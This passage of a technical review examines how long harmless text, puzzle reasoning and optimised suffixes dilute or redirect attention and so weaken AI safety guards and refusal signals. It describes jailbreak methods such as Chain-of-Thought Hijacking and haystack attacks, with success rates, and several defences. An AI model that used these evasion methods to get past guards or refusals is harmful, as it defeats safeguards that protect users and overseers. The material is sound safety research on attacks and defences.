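Attention, margin and recall were also correlated. The table shows how strongly each pair correlated across 48 data points (six guards at eight lengths). The partial correlation removes the part of each measure that length predicts.

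| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Margin and recall are linked almost by definition, because the sign of the margin decides the verdict. The link between attention and margin is more informative, but controlling for length doesn't remove the differences between guards. If PolyGuard attends more to unsafe text than other guards and is also better trained, attention and margin will correlate even if neither affects the other. Subtracting each guard's average would be a stricter test.

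The comparison across guards also shows that attention alone doesn't determine the verdict. At 32,000 words, the heads that attend most selectively to unsafe text gave it an average of 9.4% of their attention in Llama Guard 3 and 3.9% in NemotronGuardV2. Yet NemotronGuardV2 caught 25.1% of the unsafe texts, while Llama Guard 3 caught only 14.5%. The guards seem to differ in how much attention unsafe text must receive before they flag it.

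### The selective heads

A few heads do much of the reading. The 5% of heads with the most attention to the unsafe passage accounted for 28% to 52% of all such attention in the six guards. To find heads that prefer the passage consistently, Chen and colleagues compared the attention per token on the unsafe passage, which has $m$ tokens, with the attention per token on the filler, which has $n$:

$$\sigma = \frac{A_{\text{unsafe}}/m}{A_{\text{filler}}/n}$$

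A head with $\sigma = 1$ weights harmful and filler tokens equally. The example head in the softmax formula, which scores harmful tokens 3 higher than filler, has $\sigma = e^3$, or about 20. Pure dilution does not change $\sigma$.

They then ranked all $H$ heads of a guard by $\sigma$ at each of the eight lengths and computed a stability score,

$$S = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{L}\left(1 - \frac{r_L}{H}\right)$$

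where $r_L$ is the head's rank at length $L$. A head that ranks about tenth among 1,024 at every length scores 0.99. The selective heads are the top 5% by this score, and they lie mostly between 40% and 70% of the way through the layers. They continued to favour the unsafe passage strongly at every length, which fits the idea that they lose attention because of the number of competing tokens and not because they stop telling harm from filler.

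However, a head can meet this definition without responding to harm. An insult or a request for a weapon differs from Wikipedia prose in many ways, so a head that attends to any out-of-place passage would also qualify. Running the same ranking on the safe passages would show how many of the heads are specific to harm.

### Restoring the evidence

Correlations alone do not show whether lost attention causes the wrong verdicts, so Chen and colleagues tested this with two interventions, using unsafe texts of 8,000 to 32,000 words.

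The first experiment hid parts of the text from the six safety classifiers. Recall was 47.8% with the full text visible and 70.2% with only the unsafe passage and the fixed parts of the prompt visible. Replacing the passage with the same amount of filler lowered recall to 24.0%, so shortening the visible text does not help unless the harmful part remains.

The guards classified almost a quarter of these texts as unsafe when the visible part was harmless. Some guards may flag odd fragments, or the visible filler tokens may already have carried information from the unsafe passage. Either way, not every "unsafe" verdict in these experiments comes from processing the passage directly.

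The second intervention left the text unchanged. It multiplied the decision token's attention to the unsafe passage in the selective heads, then rescaled the weights to sum to 1. Multiplying by 2, 4 and 8 raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. The same change in an equal number of random heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Attention in the selective heads therefore affects the verdict.

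But the effect is small. The strongest setting recovered 6.4 points, compared with 22.4 from hiding the filler, even though it probably more than made up for the attention lost in these heads. The guards' attention to the passage had fallen by a factor of only 3 to 5 on average. If a head gives the passage 4% of its attention, multiplying by 8 and rescaling raises that to 25%. Zhu and colleagues got much larger gains from a similar change in ordinary question answering.

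Most of the damage must therefore happen elsewhere. The intervention didn't change the heads outside the top 5%, which account for about half or more of the attention to the passage. It also changed only what the decision token reads directly, so it can't recover information lost earlier if the filler disrupts the tokens in between or the encoding of the passage itself. Hiding the filler may fix all of these problems at once. But hiding the filler also removes whatever it suggests about the text as a whole, such as that the text is an encyclopedia article, which is unrelated to attention to the harmful words.

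### Chunking and sharpening

Chen and colleagues turned both interventions into practical defences that don't require knowing where the harm is. Chunked detection splits the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard on each, and labels the whole text unsafe if any piece is unsafe. Head sharpening lowers the softmax temperature only in the selective heads, to avoid strengthening attention sinks elsewhere.

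A lookup table then gives the best setting for each guard, based on the text's length and whether it is a user's prompt or a model's response. If the unmodified guard labels the text "unsafe", that verdict stands. The next table gives averages over the six guards. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are unsafe.

| Measure | Guard alone | Chunking | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
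| F1 on unsafe texts, all lengths | 64.9% | 82.0% | 76.4% |
| False alarms on safe texts | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Recall on the haystack attacks of Shah and colleagues | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| Tokens processed at 32,000 words | 1× | 2.9× | 1.8× |

Both methods helped the weakest guards most. For NemotronGuardV3, chunking raised F1 from 53.8% to 82.8%, while PolyGuard gained only 2 points. On many-shot jailbreaks, chunking raised recall to 100% for all six guards, since nearly every chunk of such a prompt contains harmful dialogue.

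Chunking increases false alarms because each piece is another chance for a guard to flag a safe text. The guards flagged 75.5% of safe 32,000-word texts when they were split into 512 pieces of 64 words, and 34.9% when they were split into 64 pieces of 512 words. An error rate of about 1 in 400 per piece is enough to produce the higher figure. The problem could be worse in practice, because the Wikipedia filler had already passed a filter that removed anything a guard might flag. Chunking also can't detect harm that depends on combining distant parts of a text, such as a request split into several harmless-looking pieces.

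Sharpening is the more interesting result for the dilution hypothesis because the guard still processes the whole text. At 32,000 words, the best fixed setting raised average F1 from 40.2% to 56.2%. Sharpening changes attention from every token in the selected heads, whereas the multiplication experiment changed it only for the decision token. This could explain sharpening's larger effect if much of the harm signal travels through intermediate tokens, but the two experiments used different measures, and this setting sharpened 10% of heads instead of 5%.

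### Other classifiers and other causes

A probe is a small, simple classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. It makes it possible to study how the model encodes harm separately from the step that reads out that encoding. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained several probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and tested them on requests hidden in up to a million tokens of code. They compared these probes with Gemini models that read the text and gave a verdict.

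| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Probe with softmax attention | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Same, with long texts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Probe that takes the highest-scoring 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% |

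The first two probes failed as dilution predicts. But the window probe found 97% of the same requests in the same kind of activations, so the model had encoded the harm clearly at or near the request, even in a very long context, and the first two probes failed to read it out. Training on long texts fixed the softmax probe without any change to its design. By the simple formula, a 40-token request among 900,000 other tokens gets half of the attention if its tokens score 10 above the rest, and a probe can evidently learn a difference about that large when it is trained on long texts.

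Flash and Pro missed no more attacks in long contexts than in short ones, so softmax models do not inevitably suffer from dilution at these lengths. Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three, did much worse in long contexts.

Poor performance on long texts can look like dilution when the classifier is just unfamiliar with their length. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) studied a guard that compares a text's last-token activation with those of 100 labelled examples and classifies the text by the closest ones. The guard's score is the probability that it rates a random unsafe text as riskier than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.742 on short texts and 0.554 on texts of more than 1,000 tokens. Replacing the short examples with longer ones raised the long-text score to 0.722.

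That is nearly the whole loss. There was little dilution in these texts, since Ronchetti found signs of the harmful topic at the beginning, middle and end. The activations had instead moved to a region where the short examples were a poor guide. Reading the activations at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised the result further, to 0.828. A trained guard may cope better with such a shift than a comparison with 100 examples does, but these results show that a last-token signal can fail in long texts even when they are harmful throughout.

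### Is a long text with one harmful passage unsafe?

All the recall figures for guards in long texts assume that a text keeps the label of the short passage inside it. When the passage made up less than 0.5% of the text, recall was about 32% for prompts and 34% for responses. Some of these misses may be reasonable, since it is unclear how the whole text should be labeled. A person labeling 32,000 words of encyclopedia text containing one rude comment might also call it safe. A request for help with a crime is different, because a chat model could act on it wherever it appears, but the benchmark mixes such requests with toxic comments and other material. Human labels for the combined texts would show how much of the lost recall comes from assuming that the passage's label applies to the whole text.

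Two other experiments suggest that ambiguity does not fully explain the changed verdicts. She et al. told their guards to ignore the retrieved documents and judge only the query or response. This reduced changed verdicts for three of the five guards on queries and for all five on responses, but many changes remained. On queries, a larger share of the remaining changes went from right to wrong in four guards.

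In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) marked the exact piece of a long agent session that a classifier had to judge and provided the earlier session as context. Even so, three language models used as classifiers were worse at separating harmful from harmless pieces when more text came before the marked piece. Alfano and colleagues don't attribute the decline to length alone, because the later parts of a session also differ in content.

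### From guards to chat models

Guards and chat models are often closely related. Three of the six guards that Chen and colleagues examined are fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the chat model in which harmless text more than doubled attack success. When the team ran the original models on the same long texts, the original Llama's most selective heads gave the unsafe passage about 1.8% of their attention at 32,000 words, compared with 3.2% to 9.4% in the three guards. If the guards still miss most of the harm while attending to it more closely, the chat model may well miss it too.

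Training a guard seems to strengthen existing heads more than it creates new ones. The ranking of heads by attention to the unsafe passage was similar in each guard and its original model, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.96. The top of the ranking changed more, and by the team's overlap measure only about 17% to 63% of the leading heads were the same. Zhou and colleagues likewise found overlapping safety heads in models fine-tuned from the same base. But they chose heads by their effect on refusal, while Chen and colleagues chose them by what the heads attend to, so the two methods may not select the same heads.

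Behavioural evidence agrees, though it covers only a few models. Chat models and guards from the same family tend to be similarly robust. GPT-oss-20b lost only a little safety in long book text, and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, which is built on it, lost less recall than any other guard. Qwen2.5-7B and PolyGuard, which is built on it, were in the middle, and Llama-3.1-8B and its guards did worst. Fine-tuning still makes a big difference, since guards built on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 14.5% to 44.5% at 32,000 words.

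Several differences may explain why the guards miss so much when the 15 larger chat models handled nearly all explicit harmful requests safely in long book text. The chat models are mostly newer and more capable, and their prompts ended with a question that directed them to the relevant text. The scoring also differs, since overlooking the harm counts as an error for a guard but as a safe response for a chat model. Guard tests can therefore reveal recognition failures that chat model tests miss.

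In a chat model, the harm signal also has to outweigh the model's tendency to comply with the request, and filler may weaken both. A guard's margin measures only the balance between two labels, so it can't show whether a long prompt weakens the harm signal or the tendency to comply faster. Measuring the refusal component in Llama-3.1-8B and the margin in the guards built on it, using the same texts, would test this directly.

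## Long reasoning before the answer and the refusal signal

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, and that thinking becomes part of its context. The request may be thousands of tokens back by the time the answer begins. If the reasoning is harmless, it could dilute attention to the request just as filler does. In the example head without a sink, a 40-token request keeps 44.5% of the attention after 1,000 tokens of unrelated reasoning, and 1.7% after 47,000.

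Reasoning about the request itself should weaken the refusal signal much less, because it tends to repeat the harmful words. If one reasoning token in 20 scored as high as the request's own tokens, the harmful tokens together would get 66% of the attention after 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 52% after 47,000. If dilution is the cause, long reasoning should weaken refusal mainly when it is about something else.

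### Reasoning about a puzzle

The main evidence comes from *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, by Jianli Zhao and four colleagues, first released in October 2025 and expanded in 2026. In an initial pilot, the open reasoning model s1-32B gave harmful answers to 27% of requests when a short placeholder replaced its reasoning, 51% when it reasoned at its natural length, and 80% when the prompt encouraged long, step-by-step reasoning.

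The pilot is weak evidence for dilution because the model was reasoning about the harmful request rather than something harmless. The encouragement to work step by step could also have led the model to treat the request as a problem to solve, regardless of how long it reasoned.

The attack combines a harmful request with a long harmless puzzle, so that most of the model's reasoning is about the puzzle. On 100 HarmBench requests, it succeeded 99% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% against o4-mini, 100% against Grok 3 Mini and 94% against Claude 4 Sonnet. The best of three earlier attacks on reasoning models reached 69%, 65%, 66% and 22%, respectively.

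The prompts also disguised the requests, so these rates do not show that the length of the reasoning caused the failures. In the published example for GPT-5, the harmful goal appears in milder words, as part of the puzzle's subject matter. A model might miss the harm in such a request even without reasoning. The team also refined its prompts according to whether the target model refused, which favours any wording that avoids a refusal, whatever the reason.

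A test on GPT-5-mini came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. The team ran the attack on 50 requests at each of three reasoning-effort settings. It succeeded on 36 requests (72%) at minimal effort, 38 (76%) at low and 34 (68%) at high, and these differences could easily be due to chance. If the attack depended on long hidden reasoning, it should have worked much less often at minimal effort.

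There are two reasons to interpret this cautiously. First, the effort setting may not have changed the length of the reasoning much. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the setting barely changed the length of two models' reasoning on arithmetic and changed it only modestly on logic problems. Second, a model that reasons little beforehand may solve the puzzle in its visible answer instead, as GPT-5 did in the published example, in which case the harmless text still comes between the request and the harmful part of the answer.

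### The refusal component as the reasoning grows

To find out what happens inside a model, the team studied Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model with 40 layers. They computed a refusal direction with the method of Arditi and colleagues and found the strongest one in layer 25. Removing it raised the share of harmful answers from 11% to 91%. Adding it while the model processed harmless instructions lowered the share it answered from 94% to 1%.

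Results are less clear in other reasoning models. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four of them and found that removing refusal directions increased harmful answers less reliably than in ordinary chat models and noticeably damaged general abilities. But the direction clearly controls refusal in Qwen3-14B, so the refusal component is a reasonable measure of that model's refusal signal.

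The team then measured how this component changes with the amount of puzzle reasoning. The model solved a puzzle that came with a harmless request, a harmful one, or a harmful one in a simple jailbreak wrapper. Its full reasoning was 47,000 tokens long. The team shortened it to 1,000, 3,000, 11,000, 21,000 and 31,000 tokens by cutting from the middle, and recorded the refusal component at the last token of each version. For both kinds of harmful request, the component in the later layers shrank as the reasoning got longer. GPT-OSS-20B showed a weaker form of the same trend between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

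The padding experiments on chat models lack this measurement. Because the cuts come from the middle, every version also ends with the same text, so the decline can't come from differences in what the model had just written.

But the team left out the reasoning about the request that normally follows the puzzle, so they measured the refusal component at the last token of the puzzle reasoning. A weak component there may only mean that the model is still processing the puzzle.

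Refusal information can fade during reasoning and come back. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, compared the activations of four reasoning models on prompts they later refused and prompts they later answered. The two groups were far apart at the first reasoning token, closer together through the middle of the reasoning, and further apart again at the end. The prompts contained no puzzles, so the pattern may differ under the attack. Still, the result suggests that the decline in Qwen3-14B would be much stronger evidence if it persisted at the token where the answer begins.

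Long reasoning might lower the refusal component for every kind of request, in which case the model would lose no information about which ones are harmful. A shrinking gap in this component between harmful and harmless requests would be evidence of dilution.

The team also compared the refusal component in successful and failed attacks, but measured it after the model had finished its response. A difference at that point could result from having written a refusal, so it is weak evidence about what caused the outcome.

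### What the attention ratio leaves out

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* explains the decline as "refusal dilution", which is the dilution hypothesis with the model's own harmless reasoning as the filler. To support this, the team measured an attention ratio,

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{t \in H} a_t}{\sum_{t \in P} a_t}$$

where $a_t$ is the attention weight on token $t$, $H$ is the set of harmful tokens in the prompt, and $P$ is the set of puzzle tokens in the prompt. The ratio fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000, and the decline was clearest in layers 15 to 35. Limited GPU memory prevented measurements at greater lengths.

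The reasoning tokens appear in neither sum, so pure dilution leaves the ratio unchanged. If a head gives 1.9% of its attention to the request and 10% to the puzzle, extra reasoning could cut both shares by three quarters, and the ratio would still be 0.190.

The drop in the ratio must come from something else. It means that attention to the request fell 17% more than attention to the puzzle. In a single head, this would correspond to a drop of about 0.18 in the harmful tokens' scores relative to the puzzle's. The simplest explanation is redirection, since attending to the puzzle's clues helps the model solve it.

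Position could also explain the fall in the ratio. The request comes after the puzzle in the prompt, so it is closer to the reasoning. If the model favours nearby tokens, the request has an advantage over the puzzle, but this advantage may fade as the reasoning gets longer. Replacing the reasoning with the same number of tokens about a different puzzle would help to separate the two explanations. The ratio should fall less if the model was attending to the clues, whereas an effect of distance would remain.

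Averaging could also produce a small drop without any change in scores. If the heads that favour the request lose attention to the reasoning faster than other heads, the ratio of the averages falls even if the ratio within each head stays the same. Averaging cannot fully explain the drop, because the team also found declines within individual heads, such as heads 8 and 13 in layer 30.

Dilution may still be present. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens of reasoning could reduce attention to the request by up to a factor of four in a head without a sink, a much larger loss than the 17% in the ratio. Reporting the share of all attention that goes to the request, as Chen and colleagues did for guard models, would measure this loss.

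The closest thing to this in the paper is a set of attention maps for ten successful attacks. As the model began the harmful part of its response, it attended mostly to the harmless reasoning and little to the request. But the reasoning was most of the text, so a map of a long refusal might look much the same. *AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks* (Nolan, 2025), a Fortune news report on the study, describes the harmful instruction as "almost completely ignored". That can't be literally true, since the model carried it out. To explain these attacks, dilution would again have to affect the harm signal more than the content of the request.

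### Removing heads and restoring attention

The team next tested whether the heads that lose attention to the request matter for refusal. They selected the 60 heads in layers 15 to 35 whose attention ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning grew longer. Disabling all 60 made the refusal components for harmful and harmless requests indistinguishable. Disabling only six of them weakened the refusal component more than disabling six random heads. Disabling six from layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than disabling six from the later layers.

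These heads therefore contribute to the refusal signal, and the earlier ones contribute more, as we would expect if they pass information about harm to the later ones. However, disabling a head removes everything it does, so the experiment doesn't show that the loss of attention that long reasoning produces in these heads is enough to cause a harmful answer.

The random heads are also a weak control. Many of them may not attend to the request however long the reasoning is, and would be unimportant for that reason alone. A stricter control would use heads that attend to the request just as much but whose attention to it doesn't decline as the reasoning grows. If disabling those heads weakened refusal equally, the decline in attention would not explain the selected heads' importance.

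A more direct test could be modeled on an experiment with prefill attacks, in which the attacker supplies the first words of the model's response. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that blocking the early response's attention to those words increased refusals by 21 percentage points, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere did not have this effect. The intervention changes which words the model attends to and controls for how much attention is removed.

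The equivalent intervention for puzzle reasoning would take successful attacks with long reasoning and restore the selected heads' attention to the request to its level at 1,000 tokens. If refusals returned, lost attention would be a cause of the failures. If the refusal component recovered but the model still complied, the failure would occur later in the process. Chen and colleagues' similar intervention in guard models had only a small effect, which is some reason to expect only a partial recovery here.

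### Reasoning about the request

The length of the reasoning seems to make little difference to whether models refuse plain harmful requests. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) controlled this length in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters by cutting the reasoning off at a fixed number of tokens, or prompting the model to keep going if it stopped early. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests in 45 categories, refusal rates hardly changed as the reasoning increased from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B's rate stayed at around 70%.

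This finding makes it unlikely that reasoning length itself causes refusals to fail, and the steep rise in the s1-32B pilot looks like an exception. The finding is not evidence against dilution by harmless reasoning, because the models were thinking about the request, and their reasoning contained harmful material more often as it grew longer. Such reasoning adds both harmful and harmless tokens to the context.

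Reasoning can even protect a refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had refused, pushed the model's activations against the refusal direction, and varied what happened to the written reasoning.

| Push against refusal | Reasoning | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
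| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Newly written during the push | 94% |
| No | Taken from the row above | 48% |

Removing the reasoning shortened the context. If dilution were the only factor, the model would have refused more often, but it complied far more often, so its original reasoning must have supported the refusal. In the last row, reasoning written during the push made the model answer almost half of the requests even when the push itself was absent. The content of the reasoning can therefore move the decision in either direction. The experiment covers one model and only requests that it already refused, so it leaves out cases where the model's reasoning normally leads to compliance.

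In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, GPT-oss-120b improved on split requests with more reasoning effort, which also suggests that reasoning about a request can help.

*The Cost of Thinking* (2025), by contrast, reports that models were easier to jailbreak with thinking mode on. Ri and colleagues found that turning it on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and that no model got better at both refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. Three of the four models tended to comply more, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. Reasoning therefore seemed to shift the models' general willingness to answer more than it improved their judgement.

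A model can also abandon a refusal during its reasoning. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels reasoning sentence by sentence and describes models that, under jailbreak prompts, drop an initial refusal, justify compliance and then break the harmful task into steps. Others go straight to harmful planning. The first pattern is an alternative explanation to dilution, because the model recognizes the harm and then justifies complying anyway. If dilution caused the failure, the reasoning should contain little or no discussion of whether the request is harmful. A simple first test would be to sort the reasoning from successful puzzle attacks by whether it contains such discussion.

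### Sudden losses of the refusal signal

Two studies of plain harmful requests found sudden drops in the refusal signal, whereas the signal should decline gradually if each harmless token takes away a little attention.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to estimate from a model's activations how likely it was to refuse. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimate rose during the reasoning and levelled off at about the same value as in well-aligned models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed formatting that closes the reasoning. They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads that suppress refusal. Disabling 3% of heads reduced attack success to below 10%.

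The long plateau is hard to reconcile with gradual dilution, since the signal stayed steady as the context grew. Heads that suppress refusal are also a different mechanism from heads that fail to detect harm. Dilution could still contribute at the end, because the closing tokens are the same in every response and have to draw information about the request from earlier text. Cutting the reasoning short did make the drop smaller and refusals more common. But Qwen3's thinking models showed little or no such drop, so such a drop probably doesn't explain the results in Qwen3-14B.

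Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found a drop in the refusal signal at the start of the reasoning. They compared three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with chat models from the same families, using refusal directions taken from the chat models' safety heads. The two kinds of model had fairly similar refusal signals while reading a harmful request. At the first generated token, the signal stayed strong in the chat models but fell sharply in the reasoning models.

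The model hasn't started reasoning at that point, so the length of its reasoning cannot be the cause. Making the model begin its reasoning with a single safety-related word reduced harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Adding the refusal direction at the same position had a similar effect. But the size of the drop in refusal signal doesn't predict how unsafe a model is. The 7-billion-parameter model lost less of the signal relative to its chat counterpart than the 8-billion-parameter model did, yet it gave more harmful answers.

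One team found the drop at the start and the other at the end, although both studied the 7- and 8-billion-parameter R1 models. Their different measures may explain this. One team used a probe on the last layer, trained on activations from the ends of texts, and the other averaged the strength of refusal directions over all layers. In both cases, the losses occur at a boundary between stages of the output rather than gradually as text accumulates.

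Several other findings suggest that the start of the reasoning often settles the outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that in distilled models, small differences in the opening sentence could fully determine whether the model refused. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026), redirecting a few early steps was usually enough to keep the rest of the reasoning safe. The redirecting phrases had to mention safety explicitly, and telling the model to think again did not work. Ri and colleagues could predict the final outcome from the activation at the first reasoning token with a score of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Once a model had written the first 20% of its reasoning, the outcome rarely changed.

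If puzzle attacks work in the same way, the model is already likely to comply before it has written much of the puzzle reasoning, and the disguised request would be a more likely cause than dilution. But these studies mostly used prompts in which the request was the only task. A model that starts with a puzzle may not settle on a response to the request until much later, which gives its own reasoning more time to interfere. Applying Ri's probe to the puzzle prompts would show which explanation is right. If it predicts compliance at the first reasoning token, most of the failure comes from the prompt, but if the prediction moves from refusal to compliance as the puzzle reasoning grows, the reasoning is the cause.

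### Responses and proposed defences

The matter remains unsettled because the 2026 studies of refusal in reasoning models did not repeat the attention measurements. *Beyond a Single Direction* cites the dilution of refusal signals as an earlier finding, but its own experiments did not involve harmless reasoning. The attack results come from models released in 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

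Before releasing *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, the researchers gave prompts, code and logs to several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. All of them acknowledged the report, and several were evaluating countermeasures. Nolan's article includes no comment from the companies.

The paper suggests monitoring the refusal signal across layers, penalising its dilution, or making the model keep attending to harmful text however long it reasons. Nolan writes that early tests of such a defence restored safety, but the discussion in the paper's 2026 version presents all three only as ideas. Making the model keep attending to harmful text would also provide the missing test of the dilution account. If the model complies because it loses that attention, maintaining it should restore refusals without making the model refuse harmless requests more often after an equally long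 puzzle.

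## Attention lost without added length

A model's attention to a harmful request can drop sharply while the prompt stays the same length. The clearest measurements come from attacks that append a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to the request and refine the suffix by automatic search. The number of tokens is fixed, so dilution cannot explain any attention the request loses during the search.

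### A suffix of fixed length

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, tracked this loss for 100 AdvBench requests in four open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each head, they added up the attention weights from the decision token to the harmful span and compared the totals with and without the suffix:

$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{p_{\text{with added text}}}{p_{\text{request alone}}}$$

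The suffix had 60 tokens throughout. In Gemma2-9B, the median rate over all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 after 2,000 steps. The rate also fell in the other three models.

Since the denominator is the request alone, the drop from 1 to 0.8 came from adding 60 tokens, and dilution could explain it. The further drop to 0.3 came from changing which 60 tokens were added.

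A formula from Srivastava and Panda gives a sense of the size of that change. Let $Z$ be the sum of the exponentials of the original tokens' scores, and $Z_+$ the same sum for the added tokens. If the original scores stay the same, adding text multiplies the attention to every part of the original prompt by

$$\frac{Z}{Z + Z_+}$$

A rate of 0.8 corresponds to $Z_+ = 0.25\,Z$, and a rate of 0.3 to $Z_+ = 2.33\,Z$, so $Z_+$ grew about ninefold with the same 60 tokens. Redirection increases $Z_+$ by raising the added tokens' scores, whereas dilution increases it by adding more tokens and would need about 560 of the initial kind to reach the same value. These estimates are rough because they treat the median as a single head and assume that the request's own scores did not drop.

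Most attention heads contribute little to refusal, so a median over all of them is a poor measure of how safety heads behave. For each prompt, Huang and colleagues examined the eight heads in Llama-2 that contributed most to refusal. Jailbreak prompts lowered the combined influence of these heads, but different attacks weakened different heads, and one attack strengthened a head.

### Replacing the added text with placeholders

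To study attacks that have no clear path from failure to success, Hu and colleagues also took finished attack prompts and replaced 12.5%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the tokens around the request with a placeholder, which changed the content but kept the length. The prompts were optimised suffixes, automatically rewritten instructions, and sets of eight example dialogues in which an assistant complies. The more of the original text remained, the more often the attack succeeded and the lower the attention rate was.

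This is good evidence that content affects attention even when length is constant. It is weaker evidence that the lost attention causes compliance, because the placeholders also remove any instructions in the text. The example dialogues may teach the model to comply, and they also contain harmful requests. The attention rate doesn't count those requests as part of the harmful span, so attention could shift from the final request to other harmful text and still be recorded as lost.

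The placeholders may also distort the comparison, because a long run of one repeated token can weaken the attention sink, leaving more attention for the request.

Two existing defences showed the same relationship in reverse, raising the attention rate and lowering attack success at stronger settings. Token Highlighter weakens the tokens that push the model most strongly towards agreeing, and SmoothLLM randomly alters several copies of the prompt and combines the answers. But both damage the attack text directly, so success would probably have dropped even if attention played no part.

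### Sharpening and its opposite

Hu and colleagues' defence lowers the softmax temperature for the prompt in every attention head, whereas Chen and colleagues sharpened only selected heads in guard models. Hu and colleagues tested their defence on attack prompts that had already succeeded, so the success rate without it was 100% by construction. The win rate is the share of 805 ordinary instructions for which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

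| Model | Attack success with sharpening | Win rate without sharpening | Win rate with sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 79.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 28% | 87.1% | 84.4% |
| Average | 51% | 83.2% | 80.7% |

Token Highlighter did about as well, with 48% attack success and a win rate of 82.9%. SmoothLLM cut attack success to 29% but lowered the win rate to 66.1%.

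Some of the drop from 100% may not come from sharpening. The models sampled their answers at random, so a prompt that worked once might have failed on a second try even without a defence. A separate test avoids this problem by running the suffix search from scratch against the sharpened models. Average attack success was 42% at the normal temperature and 23% at a fifth of it. Much of the difference comes from Qwen, where success fell from 63% to 11%, while on Llama it fell only from 11% to 9%.

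It is unclear whether sharpening works by restoring attention to the request. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may instead concentrate attention on the attack text, in which case the model could overlook the request and fail to answer it. In a successful suffix attack, the highest-scoring tokens may well be in the suffix. Counting refusals separately from irrelevant answers would help settle which explanation is right.

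Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, did nearly the opposite of sharpening. They took the 1% of connections from the user's text to the final formatting tokens with the highest attention weights and cut their contribution to a tenth. The success rate of a set of suffix attacks dropped from 60% to 9% in Gemma2-2B, 16% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by about 2 points at most. Sharpening strengthens the strongest connections, so if weakening them protects Llama-3.1-8B, sharpening probably does not protect the same model simply by bringing attention back to the request.

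Newer defences tend to target selected attention heads. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) rescales their outputs by factors that depend on the prompt. It also describes an earlier method, DeTAM, that changes the attention of heads sensitive to jailbreaks.

### What the decision token reads instead

Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how much each part of the prompt contributes, which attention weights alone do not show. Let $y$ be the total attention output at the decision token in one layer, and $y_T$ the part that comes from a segment $T$ of the prompt. The segment's dominance is

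$$D_T = \frac{\langle y_T, y \rangle}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

and the dominance scores of all segments sum to 1. The team compared optimised suffixes with five other kinds, including random strings, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and handwritten demands to comply. In Gemma2-2B, the optimised suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as the others, and the harmful request's own contribution almost vanished.

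To test causation, the researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and prevented the formatting tokens right before the response from attending to the suffix. Nearly all the attacks then failed, whereas blocking the suffix's other connections only occasionally made an attack fail. The researchers also took 300 pairs of a failed and a successful attack on the same request, and copied the attention outputs at these formatting tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. The attention outputs at these few tokens thus largely determine whether the model complies.

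Blocking the suffix removes its pull on attention and also the information it carries. Yin and colleagues, in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, come closer to separating the two. For each token $k$, they multiplied the attention weight $a_k$ by a measure of how far its value vector $v_k$ points towards refusal in that head:

$$z_k = a_k \cdot \frac{\langle v_k, r \rangle - \mu}{s}$$

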